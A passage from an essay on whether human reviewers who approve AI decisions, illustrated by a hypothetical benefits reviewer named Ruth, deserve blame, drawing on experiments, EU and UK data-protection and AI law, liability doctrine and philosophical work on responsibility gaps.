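*Don't blame me* avoids one of these problems by giving its 274 participants a task of their own. They watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each video something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a list of six actions appeared. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six or only from the four, two or one that a simulated AI had not greyed out as unsafe. They had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. The correct action was always available in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever they did.

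Afterwards, participants who could select only one action felt less morally responsible than those in any other group. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another.

People in the one-option group could still refuse, so formally they had the same two choices as Ruth. But refusing didn't save the drone, and participants across all groups refused in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Ruth's refusal does stop a letter, so she probably falls somewhere between the one-option group and the rest, depending on what happens to the letters she stops.

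Participants given one option made better and faster decisions, since the AI had left them only the right answer. The other participants crashed more drones during the first nine rounds, so their stronger sense of responsibility may partly reflect their actual mistakes. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of having a choice.

Participants given two or four options, with some of the wrong answers removed, were no more accurate than those given six. Performance improved only when participants had no meaningful choice left. An organisation may not be able to use the same interface to get the best decisions and a person who feels responsible for them. It is also unclear what that person adds if she is there only to follow the AI's single suggestion.

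The one-option group's sense of responsibility was fairly accurate, because they had very little influence. The other groups' results are more troubling, because people who had picked from two useless options in the final round felt more responsible than people who had only one, even though no choice could have prevented the final crash. *Don't blame me* warns that designers may be tempted to exploit this by offering pseudo-choices. Ruth's agency could add a button marked "refer for further review" and send those letters to a queue that nobody reads. She would probably feel more responsible for the letters she approved. If the manual-mode experiments are a guide, other people would also blame her more for not pressing it.

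## What the law asks of the person who signs

An extra button can also change which rules an organisation must follow. Data protection law in the EU and the UK is stricter about decisions software makes alone than about decisions a person makes with its help. An agency therefore has a legal reason to put someone like Ruth in the process and to insist that she decides. Crootof and colleagues list such "regulatory arbitrage" among the ways the law encourages organisations to keep a human in the loop. But if the agency tells a regulator in writing that Ruth decides every claim, it also puts on record that the wrong refusal was her decision.

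### When a signature takes a decision out of the rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone housing support surely has such effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

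Regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would have made the article easy to avoid because one click by Ruth would make the decision partly human. In 2019, when the GDPR still applied in the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, summarised its own guidance and that of its European counterparts. Under that guidance, reviewers had to weigh up the system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely, and have the "authority and competence" to go against it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) adds that reviewers should be confident nobody will penalise them for an override. If they routinely agree and can't show that they genuinely assessed the outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

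Ruth would probably fail this test. She may have agreed with nearly every letter because most of them were right. But her only evidence that she assessed them is a column of time stamps, one every two minutes and 24 seconds, which suggests that she didn't.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to such a review in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. It said its software only flagged cases, which a specialist team then examined and decided. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges found that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act, and they held it against Uber that it had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. The same court ordered another ride-hailing company, Ola, to disclose information about automated systems that included a fraud score for drivers.

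In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank in Germany had refused a woman a loan after getting her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks took the decisions. The judges reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in the law, because the bank, which took the final step, might be unable to explain the score, while SCHUFA, which could explain it, would not be covered.

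By that reasoning, the software's verdict could be the decision in Ruth's office, and her approval a formality. This isn't certain, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations and the court did not define "strongly". But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse in almost every case. An agency whose reviewer rejects three letters in a thousand would have trouble claiming that it relies on its software less than those banks relied on the score.

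### The British test

The UK has had its own version since 5 February 2026, when the main provisions on automated decisions in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came into force. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A minister can declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that a particular arrangement does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore decide that an approval step like Ruth's is enough.

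The same section of the Act sets a much lower bar for Britain's intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Giving someone a reject button would probably be enough to meet this standard, even if nobody ever pressed it. Parliament evidently could have let ordinary organisations comply with a bare approval step too, but it chose a stricter rule for them.

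Failing the test matters less than it used to in the UK. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO as saying that the Act replaces "a prohibition with exceptions" with "a right of challenge with safeguards". Software may now take most significant decisions alone if the organisation informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. If a housing claim depends partly on a disability, the agency needs either explicit consent or a combination of legal grounds, including a substantial public interest.

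This could help reviewers. An agency that no longer has to pretend that Ruth decides all 200 claims could have her examine only the ones that people contest. If ten claimants a day contested theirs, she'd have 48 minutes for each. But this would help only the people who contest, and the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege that hardly any patients did.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Courts will have to take a statutory code into account, but the code is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

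Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party body, wants ministers to act sooner, and in a report of 14 September 2026 it recommended that they use their powers to strengthen the safeguards. The committee says in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that having a human in the loop is not enough to make human involvement meaningful. As Crick (2026) describes the committee's standard in *Human rights in the loop*, the reviewer must be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that the system's output has not shaped. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

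The committee also objected that UK law mostly burdens the organisations that use AI rather than the companies that design it. Its recommendations are not law. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, and the campaign group Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments.

A ruling that Ruth's involvement was not meaningful would be bad for the agency, but Ruth could show it to anyone who accused her of having made the decision. It would not clear her by itself, because these rules govern what the agency owes the claimant.

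### What an organisation must give its overseers

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the reviewer's working conditions. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The Act would therefore very likely cover an EU agency with software like Ruth's. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider (the company that develops the system), and Article 26 to the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

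| EU rule | Who must act | Duty | What it could mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Provider | Enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits and to spot anomalies | The vendor warns her about duplicate payslips |
| Article 14 | Provider | Enable them to remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen, or material for a training course |
| Article 14 | Provider | Enable them to interpret an output, and to disregard, override or reverse it | The payslips appear beside the draft, and a rejected letter stays in the office |
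| Article 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The agency trains her and backs her when she overrides |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months | Someone notices that refusals have doubled since an update |

Neither article sets a minimum time per case. Ruth's lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to open the file, and the agency could reply that the phrase means technical help. Article 14 is much more specific about one technology, remote biometric identification (such as facial recognition in a crowd). At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

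No court has had to interpret "support" under these rules, because they don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an EU law amending the AI Act, came into force six days earlier (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like the one in Ruth's office, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

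In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act puts the duty concerning automation bias on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the parties that should bear it. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but much of the bias comes from the workplace, which the deployer controls. The provider can put a warning on the screen but can't lower a quota of 200. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention automation bias.

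Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that awareness is the right thing to require. Such a requirement is hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to establish what a reviewer was aware of, and awareness may not change what she does. Skitka's results support the second point, since teaching students about the bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold providers and deployers accountable together. This seems better, because a standard could specify something an inspector can measure, such as how many planted errors reviewers catch.

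The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch* (2025) similarly warns that adding a human to the process should not serve "to deflect accountability for the system's decisions". The AI Act partly follows this principle by fining providers and deployers rather than the employee who oversees the system. But a doctor who buys a diagnostic tool for her own practice doesn't have this protection, because she is both the deployer and the overseer.

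### Who can be made to pay

Suppose Ruth's agency is in England and the man who lost his flat wants compensation. To win a negligence claim, he must show that she owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of a reasonable person in her job, and that this caused his loss. He may be unable to show that she owed him the duty. In *Jones v Department of Employment*, in the late 1980s, the English Court of Appeal held that an official who had wrongly refused a man unemployment benefit owed him no duty of care, partly because he could appeal against the refusal instead. The man who lost his flat would probably have to appeal too, which might get him the housing support but not the flat.

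A radiologist in England clearly owes her patient a duty of care. But her employer is normally liable for her negligence in the course of her work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and the US states have a similar doctrine. If she is a National Health Service hospital doctor, the health service pays the damages.

Vicarious liability protects employees financially, because the employer usually pays, but it still requires proof that an employee was at fault. To win damages from the hospital this way, a patient's lawyer has to prove that the radiologist was negligent. The lawyer could instead argue that the hospital ran an unsafe system, with too many scans and too little time. That claim focuses on the people who set the workload, but it requires internal records, whereas the case against the radiologist may need only the scan and her report.

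English law doesn't fully release the employee from liability either. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father at work. The employer's insurer paid the father, then sued the son in the employer's name to recover the money, and won in the House of Lords. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct, so much of the protection employees have in practice comes from that agreement.

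Other countries write stronger protection into law. In Germany, Article 34 of the constitution generally makes the state liable when an official breaches a duty to a member of the public, and the state can recover the money from the official only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. If Ruth worked in Germany, she would be unlikely to have to pay out of her own savings for overlooking one payslip.

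Product liability falls on the manufacturer, and the claimant has to prove only that a defective product caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect and another person's act or omission together cause the damage, that person's part in it doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The maker of a diagnostic system couldn't pay a patient less because a radiologist missed its error, although national law may let the maker seek a contribution from the radiologist or her employer.

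The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss, so it would probably exclude the man who missed out on housing support. In the US, the Miami verdict against Tesla shows that such claims can succeed, but Tschider argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that people harmed by unsafe AI products still have very few legal options. When the manufacturer is that hard to sue, they have more reason to sue the reviewer and her employer.

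### Silva Urdaneta's test

In October 2026 the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposed a way for courts to decide whether a reviewer was at fault, outlined in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). A court would ask whether the reviewer had a "material capacity to control" the process and whether she used it, rather than treating her signature as enough to establish fault.

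Her test, developed for Spain and France, has four conditions: access to the relevant information, a functional understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. Ruth has the power to intervene but too little access to the information, as under Sterz and colleagues' conditions. She also lacks a functional understanding of the software, and whether she can really contradict it depends on what her manager does when she misses her quota. The four conditions omit time and attention, which is a weakness because a shortage of either can leave all four unmet. A court could address this by asking whether she had the capacity in practice, in this case and on that day.

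Silva Urdaneta treats traceability, the ability to reconstruct what happened, as a matter of evidence rather than a fifth condition of control. This distinction is useful because detailed logs would help Ruth prove how little time she had without giving her more time.

Bad oversight alone wouldn't make anyone liable under the proposal, because the claimant must still show that it caused the loss. This is hard if even a careful reviewer might have missed the error. Silva Urdaneta suggests that courts could sometimes use the doctrine of loss of chance, which compensates people for losing a chance of a better outcome. If a French court found that a proper review would have had a 60 percent chance of catching an error that cost someone €10,000, it could award €6,000. If the employer's quota had made a proper review impossible, the employer would be the obvious party to pay.

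A reviewer's lack of control also wouldn't automatically make the deployer or provider liable. The court would have to find out who controlled the technical, organisational and decisional conditions that mattered. This is fairer than assuming that the largest company is at fault, but it could leave a claimant with nobody to sue if control was divided among enough parties, an example of Matthias's responsibility gap. Under the proposal, a court can use Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act to help decide what a careful organisation would have done, but breaking them doesn't by itself create liability.

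The rules on employers could still leave a bank clerk who approves an AI verdict much more exposed to liability in Spain than in France. In France, since a 2000 Cour de cassation ruling, an employee who stays within the task her employer gave her is generally not personally liable to outsiders. Under Spain's civil code, an employer can escape liability by proving that it took proper care to prevent the damage, and an employer that does pay can seek the money from the employee.

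Silva Urdaneta's proposal is an academic argument that no court has to follow. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* makes a compatible recommendation, which is that UK and EU law should recognise that humans are more effective in some arrangements than in others, and assign responsibility accordingly.

### The employer pays, but the reviewer can lose her career

Under these rules, employers and insurers usually pay the damages, both because they are liable and because few employees could afford to. A claimant's lawyer has little reason to pursue Ruth's savings when she works for an agency with a budget. The human operator therefore doesn't usually absorb the whole impact of a failure. If only people who bore the financial cost counted as moral crumple zones, few employees in these legal systems would qualify.

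But people can lose more than money. In the US, an insurer that settles a malpractice claim on a doctor's behalf must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that hospitals check before they let a doctor practise. A doctor who pays nothing may still have to explain the case to every future employer. The insurer doesn't have to report the doctor if the settlement is only on the hospital's behalf, so it matters a great deal whether the claim names the doctor.

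Professional discipline is separate from compensation too. In the UK, the General Medical Council can bring a doctor before a tribunal that may suspend her or strike her off the register. The purpose is to protect patients and public confidence, so an employer's payment to the family doesn't end the disciplinary case.

The case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician in England, shows how far personal liability can go even when no AI is involved. In 2011 a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, died of sepsis at a hospital in Leicester after she failed to recognise how ill he was. She was covering for absent colleagues that day, and a computer failure had delayed his blood results. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015. A tribunal suspended her for a year, but the General Medical Council wanted her struck off and won a court ruling to that effect in January 2018. The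 Court of Appeal reversed it in August. No insurer could take on the conviction for her, though she had made serious clinical errors and so wasn't an innocent person taking the blame for a machine.

The closest example involving automation is Uber's safety driver, who faced a criminal charge while the company settled with the victim's family, as the JOLT Digest points out. Companies can also get criminal records, as Airbus and Air France did in Paris, but a fine harms an airline less than a conviction harms someone looking for work.

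Ruth is unlikely to be prosecuted over a payslip and has no licence to lose, so her main risk is dismissal. In Great Britain, an employee with enough service can claim unfair dismissal. The tribunal will consider whether her employer acted reasonably, so she could raise the quota there. But she could do so only after losing her job, and most of the evidence about how the agency set the quota would be in its own files.

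## Whether a reviewer without control can deserve blame

An employment tribunal could find that the agency dismissed Ruth unfairly without deciding whether she deserved blame, because it would be judging her employer's conduct. The man who lost his flat may care more about Ruth's conduct. There is a short argument that he shouldn't blame her, based on two conditions that many philosophers accept.

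### The argument from control

Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, states the conditions in general terms. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if her action caused it and she was aware, in some form, of its possible moral consequences. Many writers on AI ask for control instead of bare causation, meaning that the person could have made a difference. For someone who approves AI verdicts, the argument runs:

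1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she could have affected whether it happened and could have known what was at stake.
2. Someone who merely ratifies an AI's verdicts could not have affected the outcome and could not have known what was at stake.
3. Therefore, she does not deserve blame for the harm.

(Premise 1 has "could have known" because "knew" would let a reviewer excuse herself by never opening a file.)

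The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to hold the reviewer responsible must reject a premise, hold her responsible for something other than the harm, or hold her responsible without blaming her.

Premise 2 doesn't quite fit Ruth, who can open any file and reject any letter. But she can't open all 200. On the earlier figures, she has time to check 40 properly. If she picks them at random, she'll miss the man's letter four times out of five, however conscientious she is, and it would be unfair to blame her for that. But if she never opens any files, she gives up a one-in-five chance of catching the mistake, and the man can fairly blame her for that.

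*Don't blame me* applies the same two conditions to people who oversee AI. It argues that if an AI left the overseer one suitable option and one unsuitable one, oversight would be ineffective and holding her responsible would be unreasonable. This seems wrong, because one suitable option is enough for someone who can tell which it is. Ruth always has a suitable option, since each letter should either go out or not, but her difficulty is telling which option that is.

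### Blame for an earlier choice

One reply is that people who lack control can still deserve blame for an earlier choice, as a drunk driver does when he can no longer control his car. The same could be true of Ruth if she opened files in her first month, found nothing wrong and gradually stopped. She could have kept opening them, and she could have known that some refusals would be wrong. To deserve blame, she didn't need to foresee a duplicate payslip, just as the driver doesn't need to know whom he'll hit.

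Baum and colleagues use a related distinction, between the chance to respond to a danger when it arises and the earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. Someone may have had the earlier chance but not the later one. They use this to show that people can owe an explanation for harm they couldn't foresee, a weaker claim than that they deserve blame. But it also means that "I couldn't have known about this letter" isn't always a complete excuse.

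Tracing Ruth's responsibility back to her decision to take the job is much less convincing. If the quota was 40 when she joined and the manager later raised it to 200, she couldn't have foreseen the conditions. If the advertisement mentioned 200, she could have, but she may have needed the job to pay her rent, whereas the drunk driver could have taken a taxi. The agency would also have hired someone else if she had refused. Being replaceable wouldn't excuse a serious wrong, but accepting an ordinary office job isn't one. Economic pressure excuses less as the likely harm grows, so an officer couldn't justify approving bombing targets in 20 seconds each by saying he needed the salary.

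Ruth's decision to stop reading files is a better candidate for blame, though she may never have actually decided to stop. Research on automation bias suggests that people drift into relying on a machine, and that instructions don't reliably prevent it. Each file she opened would also have put her further behind. So it's fairest to judge her by what she could have done with little effort, such as opening a few files at random or telling her manager in writing that she couldn't check 200 letters a day. If she did neither, she deserves some blame. If she warned her manager and the manager ignored her, most of the blame belongs to the manager.

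The agency itself had earlier chosen to use the software. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, discusses the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's argument that people who delegate a decision remain fully responsible for it. On his view, hospital managers who let a machine decide how to divide a budget are as responsible for the result as if they'd divided it themselves. Danaher objects that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the resulting decision isn't. For example, two farmers who disagree about a shared field may be right to take the dispute to an arbitrator, whatever the arbitrator decides.

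Danaher's objection concerns choices with no clearly right answer. But the man had either one payslip or two, and the agency could have tested whether the software got that right. So the objection does little to protect the agency from blame, and Di Nucci's argument gives the man a reason to look beyond Ruth for who is responsible.

### Answering for an office

A minister may resign over a mistake by officials she has never met, and a ship's captain answers for a grounding that happened while he was asleep. If responsibility always required control, these practices would be unjust. But they are useful because they give powerful people a reason to find out what their subordinates are doing. Ruth also holds an office, though a modest one, and its purpose is to make sure the letters are right. So she might have to answer for wrong letters whether or not she could have caught them.

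Military commanders are a closer comparison, because they sometimes answer for machines. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon that then commits a war crime. The armed forces he describes prefer to treat the case like artillery fire. An officer who orders a bombardment accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks holding the officer responsible becomes less fair as weapons gain more freedom to choose their own targets, until the officer is answering for decisions he didn't control.

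Even where such blame is fair, it depends on the powers that come with the office. A minister can replace staff, move money and change procedures. A captain decides who keeps watch, and a commander could have left the weapon in its hangar. They may not control a particular event, but they have a lot of control over the conditions that make it likely. Ruth, by contrast, formally controls each letter but can't hire a colleague, lower the quota or switch off the software.

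By this test, the manager's position is the one that matters. In an AI company, too, someone who can delay a model's release and order more tests resembles a captain much more than a contractor who scores the model's answers does.

Ruth's office does give her some duties, such as reporting faults she notices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that responsibility can concern what someone ought to do in the future as well as who was at fault in the past. Baum and colleagues treat an overseer's duties as separate from the deployer's duty to appoint a competent overseer, so Ruth's diligence wouldn't excuse the agency for giving her an impossible job. They also argue for delaying the use of any system that nobody can properly oversee, which in Ruth's case only the agency can do.

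The examples of ministers and captains are also weaker evidence about blame than they seem. When a minister resigns over an official's mistake, many people think well of her for it. They seem to believe she owed the public something, without believing she did wrong.

### Owing an explanation without being at fault

The reviewer may have owed an explanation. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era* (2022), whether people should blame someone who is answerable depends on how good her explanation is.

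In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener defends a demanding version of answerability, which he calls strict moral answerability. On this view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if she was not at fault. Kiener takes "strict" from the law, where strict liability can lead to punishment or damages even for someone who took every care. But someone who is strictly answerable can avoid blame by showing that she took care.

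Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. Kiener holds that the parents are entitled to an answer from the driver, because he caused the death and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people. If the driver dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the parents and add to the harm.

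Kiener builds on John Gardner's view that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to act on it. If you can't take your children to the beach today, you still have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver can't undo the death, so the next best thing is to answer to the parents. Kiener claims that this best explains what the driver owes them, but doesn't claim it is conclusive. David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgment he would need to reconsider. One could also say that the driver should talk to the parents out of ordinary decency. In a later book, Kiener (2025) presents the case as a paradox of three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true.

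Ruth probably meets Kiener's conditions. The letter needed her approval as well as the software's draft, and Kiener counts even a small contribution as enough. A reviewer is also supposedly there to guard against wrong refusals. But it is unclear whether Ruth has that obligation if the agency gave her no means of meeting it, because Kiener ties people's specific obligations to their roles and skills.

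Suppose Ruth is answerable. If the man asks why she approved the letter, she can say that she had two minutes and 24 seconds, that the software is usually right, and that she didn't open his payslips. Kiener doesn't require a technical explanation. In the driver's case, "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control" may be enough, but the same answer would be enough for Ruth only if it were true.

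He might also ask why the software refused him. Ruth can give an honest account of what she did, but she doesn't know the answer. Baum and colleagues point out that a person is still entitled to an answer even if whoever owes it can't reconstruct how the machine reached its result. The man can therefore insist on a reason from someone with access to the calculation, such as the agency or the vendor. If the agency sends only Ruth to talk to him, he may get a sincere apology without learning about the payslip.

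Kiener thinks that AI harms usually leave many people answerable, including engineers, testers, users and executives. One person's answerability doesn't reduce another's, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them. He thinks it's impractical to make everyone answer, but arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. An agency that prints only Ruth's name on its letters has singled her out. Kiener allows that it may be appropriate to approach the people with more responsibility first, who here would be the manager and the vendor.

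This reply does not refute the argument from control, because it is not a claim that Ruth deserves blame. Kiener wants people to treat blame as an open question until the answers reveal a fault. That may be hard in practice, because participants in experiments readily blamed the human when an AI was involved. For someone in Ruth's position, being asked to explain herself in public could feel much like punishment.

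### Endorsing a verdict one can't change

Suppose any letter Ruth rejects goes to a colleague instructed to approve it. Her decision now makes no difference to the man, so by premise 1 she can't deserve blame for what happens to him. But she may still do wrong by signing. The letter says that a named person has considered his claim. If Ruth knows that nobody has, she is helping to mislead him, and if she knows the refusal is wrong, she is endorsing an injustice.

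She might reply that somebody else would have signed anyway. An example by Harry Frankfurt, which Kiener discusses, suggests that this isn't enough. A neuroscientist is ready to interfere with a man's brain if the man shows any sign of not doing a certain act. The man does it of his own accord, so the neuroscientist never steps in. The man couldn't have avoided the act, but he still seems responsible for it. Ruth's colleague, like the neuroscientist, would have stepped in but didn't need to. If the man is responsible, premise 1 is too strong, because a person can be responsible for something that would have happened whatever she chose.

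Her reason for signing matters, though. If Ruth no longer cares whether the letters are right, her colleague's instructions didn't influence her and don't excuse her. If she has rejected three such letters, seen all three sent anyway and signed the fourth because objecting was pointless, she has a much better excuse.

Her wrong is also smaller if she doesn't know about the payslip. She has still put her name to a review she knows was thin, but she hasn't knowingly endorsed an unjust refusal. How much blame she deserves for signing depends partly on how hard it would have been to be honest. If the form has a comment box, she could easily have written "not checked against payslips" in it. It's harder to blame her if her only alternative was to resign.

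This kind of complicity is a reason to blame Ruth for the endorsement, but it doesn't justify blaming her for the whole loss of the flat. Someone who accepts this argument can therefore still think she is taking far more blame than she deserves.

### The dispute over responsibility gaps

If the argument from control applied to everyone involved, nobody would be to blame for the refusal. Porter (2021) describes arguments for such "responsibility gaps" as depending on the same two conditions, control and knowledge. The main positions in the dispute have different consequences for someone like Ruth.

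Sparrow thinks the responsibility gap is real. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers can't be responsible if they weren't negligent and couldn't predict what the aircraft would do. The commander didn't control its choice. Nobody can hold the aircraft responsible, because that would require being able to punish it, and it can't suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions to escape a commander's control but aren't mature enough to be responsible for them. He believes a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons is unethical.

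He accepts that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects the speed of battle to force humans out of the decision, and he thinks a version of the problem would remain even if they stayed. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets radar data and displays icons for friends and enemies. If an icon is wrong, it's unclear whether the pilot is responsible for shooting. The Oxford Uehiro Centre similarly warns that a controlling human might be "formally responsible in situations where he is not actually responsible".

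Ruth relies on the software's income figure much as the pilot relies on the icon. Sparrow's reasoning suggests that the agency, like his army, must either leave the man with nobody to hold responsible or hold Ruth responsible unfairly. But her case probably isn't a true responsibility gap, because counting a payslip twice is an ordinary defect that a competent vendor could have found. Sparrow allows that programmers are responsible if they were negligent.

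Sven Nyholm's 2018 account is more optimistic. As Danaher summarises it, people can be responsible for machines they supervise and direct, as they can for other people, even if they don't control the immediate cause of the harm. This account fits the manager better than Ruth. The agency would probably list Ruth as the supervisor on its organisation chart, but she doesn't set the software's goals, decide when it runs or correct it when it goes wrong. Someone who could do none of those things with a team of people wouldn't really be supervising them. An institution could wrongly apply Nyholm's account to whoever has "oversight" in her job title.

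In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) rejects the idea of a gap altogether. According to Danaher, he argues that if we can trace responsibility to a human, there's no gap, and if we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, then the demand for a culprit is mistaken. This helps Ruth, because the man's need for someone to blame can't by itself make her blameworthy.

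This is less good for the man who was refused, who may have no right to have someone blamed but still be entitled to an explanation and some money. Danaher cites a European Commission report that separates a culpability gap (nobody to blame) from an accountability gap (nobody to explain publicly what happened) and a compensation gap (nobody to pay). Tigard's argument is most convincing about the culpability gap. It doesn't show that anyone will explain the refusal or pay for the flat.

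Danaher himself thinks we should welcome some responsibility gaps when we face tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something that matters. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may feel guilty whomever she saves. Handing such choices to other people only moves the burden. Danaher's example is content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that the rest of us don't have to. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but this helps only if we don't then look for a human to hold responsible. Danaher warns that rushing to do so can create the moral crumple zones that Elish describes.

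If Ruth's software had to choose which of two equally needy families gets the last flat, Danaher's argument would be a reason not to make her sign the result. Signing would put back on her the burden that the machine was meant to remove. But he would let machines make such choices only if they are reliable, and only after an open discussion of whether the choice is really tragic. The refused claim meets neither condition. Nobody had to sacrifice anything to count the payslip correctly, so the agency can't use his argument to say that nobody is responsible.

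### Three versions of Ruth

So far, Ruth has lacked several things at once. Separating them shows that the replies can lead to different judgments of the same person. In each version of her case, the man's refusal is wrong and Ruth approves it. In the two versions where she has more time, she reviews 40 letters a day, with 12 minutes for each.

| | No time | Time but no information | Time and information but no authority |
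|---|---|---|---|
| Her situation | 200 letters a day. She can open the payslips and stop a letter | She can stop a letter, but sees only the draft | She finds the duplicate payslip, but letters she rejects go out anyway |
| Argument from control | Little blame for missing this letter | No blame for missing it | No blame for the lost flat |
| Blame for an earlier choice | Some, if she stopped opening files | Some, if she never asked to see the payslips | Little, since she did the check |
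| Answerability | She can explain how she chose which letters to check | She can explain what she couldn't see | She can explain the mistake, but also has to explain her signature |
| Complicity | She signed for a review she knew was hurried | She signed for a review she knew was empty | She signed a refusal she knew was wrong |

The table omits the office reply because it is the same for all three. None of them has a minister's or captain's powers, so the reply is always to send the man to the manager.

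The largest disagreement is about the Ruth with no authority. She has the best defence against blame for the lost flat, since she did the job properly and couldn't stop the letter. But she is also the only one who knowingly signed an unjust refusal, and she can deserve blame for signing it even if she deserves none for the loss. She might also have had influence beyond her reject button. If she could have telephoned the man and told him to appeal, she could have affected the outcome, and premise 2 isn't true of her. The agency might have disciplined her for calling, which makes her silence easier to forgive but doesn't mean she had no choice.

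The extra time makes ignorance harder to excuse for the Ruth with no information. She has 12 minutes to notice that the draft gives her nothing to check, and she can easily ask for the payslips. If the agency says no, she is close to blameless. She could still reject every refusal she can't verify, which would protect this man. But that would hold up everyone's decision, and the agency would probably replace her within a week with somebody who approves them.

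Only the Ruth who was short of time could have both found the mistake and stopped the letter, so her own choices matter most. Whether she deserves blame depends on how she usually used her two minutes and 24 seconds, and we can learn very little about that from one wrong letter.

The man's lawyer would have trouble using their files to tell the three Ruths apart. Of the two whose approvals are 12 minutes apart, one couldn't see the payslips and the other couldn't stop the letter, but the time stamps might mislead him into thinking that both had every chance to get it right.

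## Ways to match responsibility to control

Of the three Ruths, the one with 200 letters a day needs time, the one who sees only the draft needs the payslips, and the one whose rejected letters go out anyway needs the power to stop them. The agency could change each job to provide what is missing. It could also move the important decisions to an earlier stage, where someone can make them properly, or hold the people who already have control responsible for the results.

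### A legal limit on the quota

American law already limits how fast one kind of reviewer may work. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that technicians at some laboratories were rushing through Pap smears, the slides used to screen for cervical cancer, and missing signs of disease. Congress passed a law the next year, and the rules under it allow a technician to examine at most 100 slides a day, over no less than eight hours, which leaves almost five minutes for each. The rules also forbid laboratories to use the maximum as a performance target.

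Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues studied technicians who, much like Ruth, looked at the parts of each slide that a machine picked out. In a small study published in 2010, they found that workloads above 100 slides a day significantly reduced accuracy.

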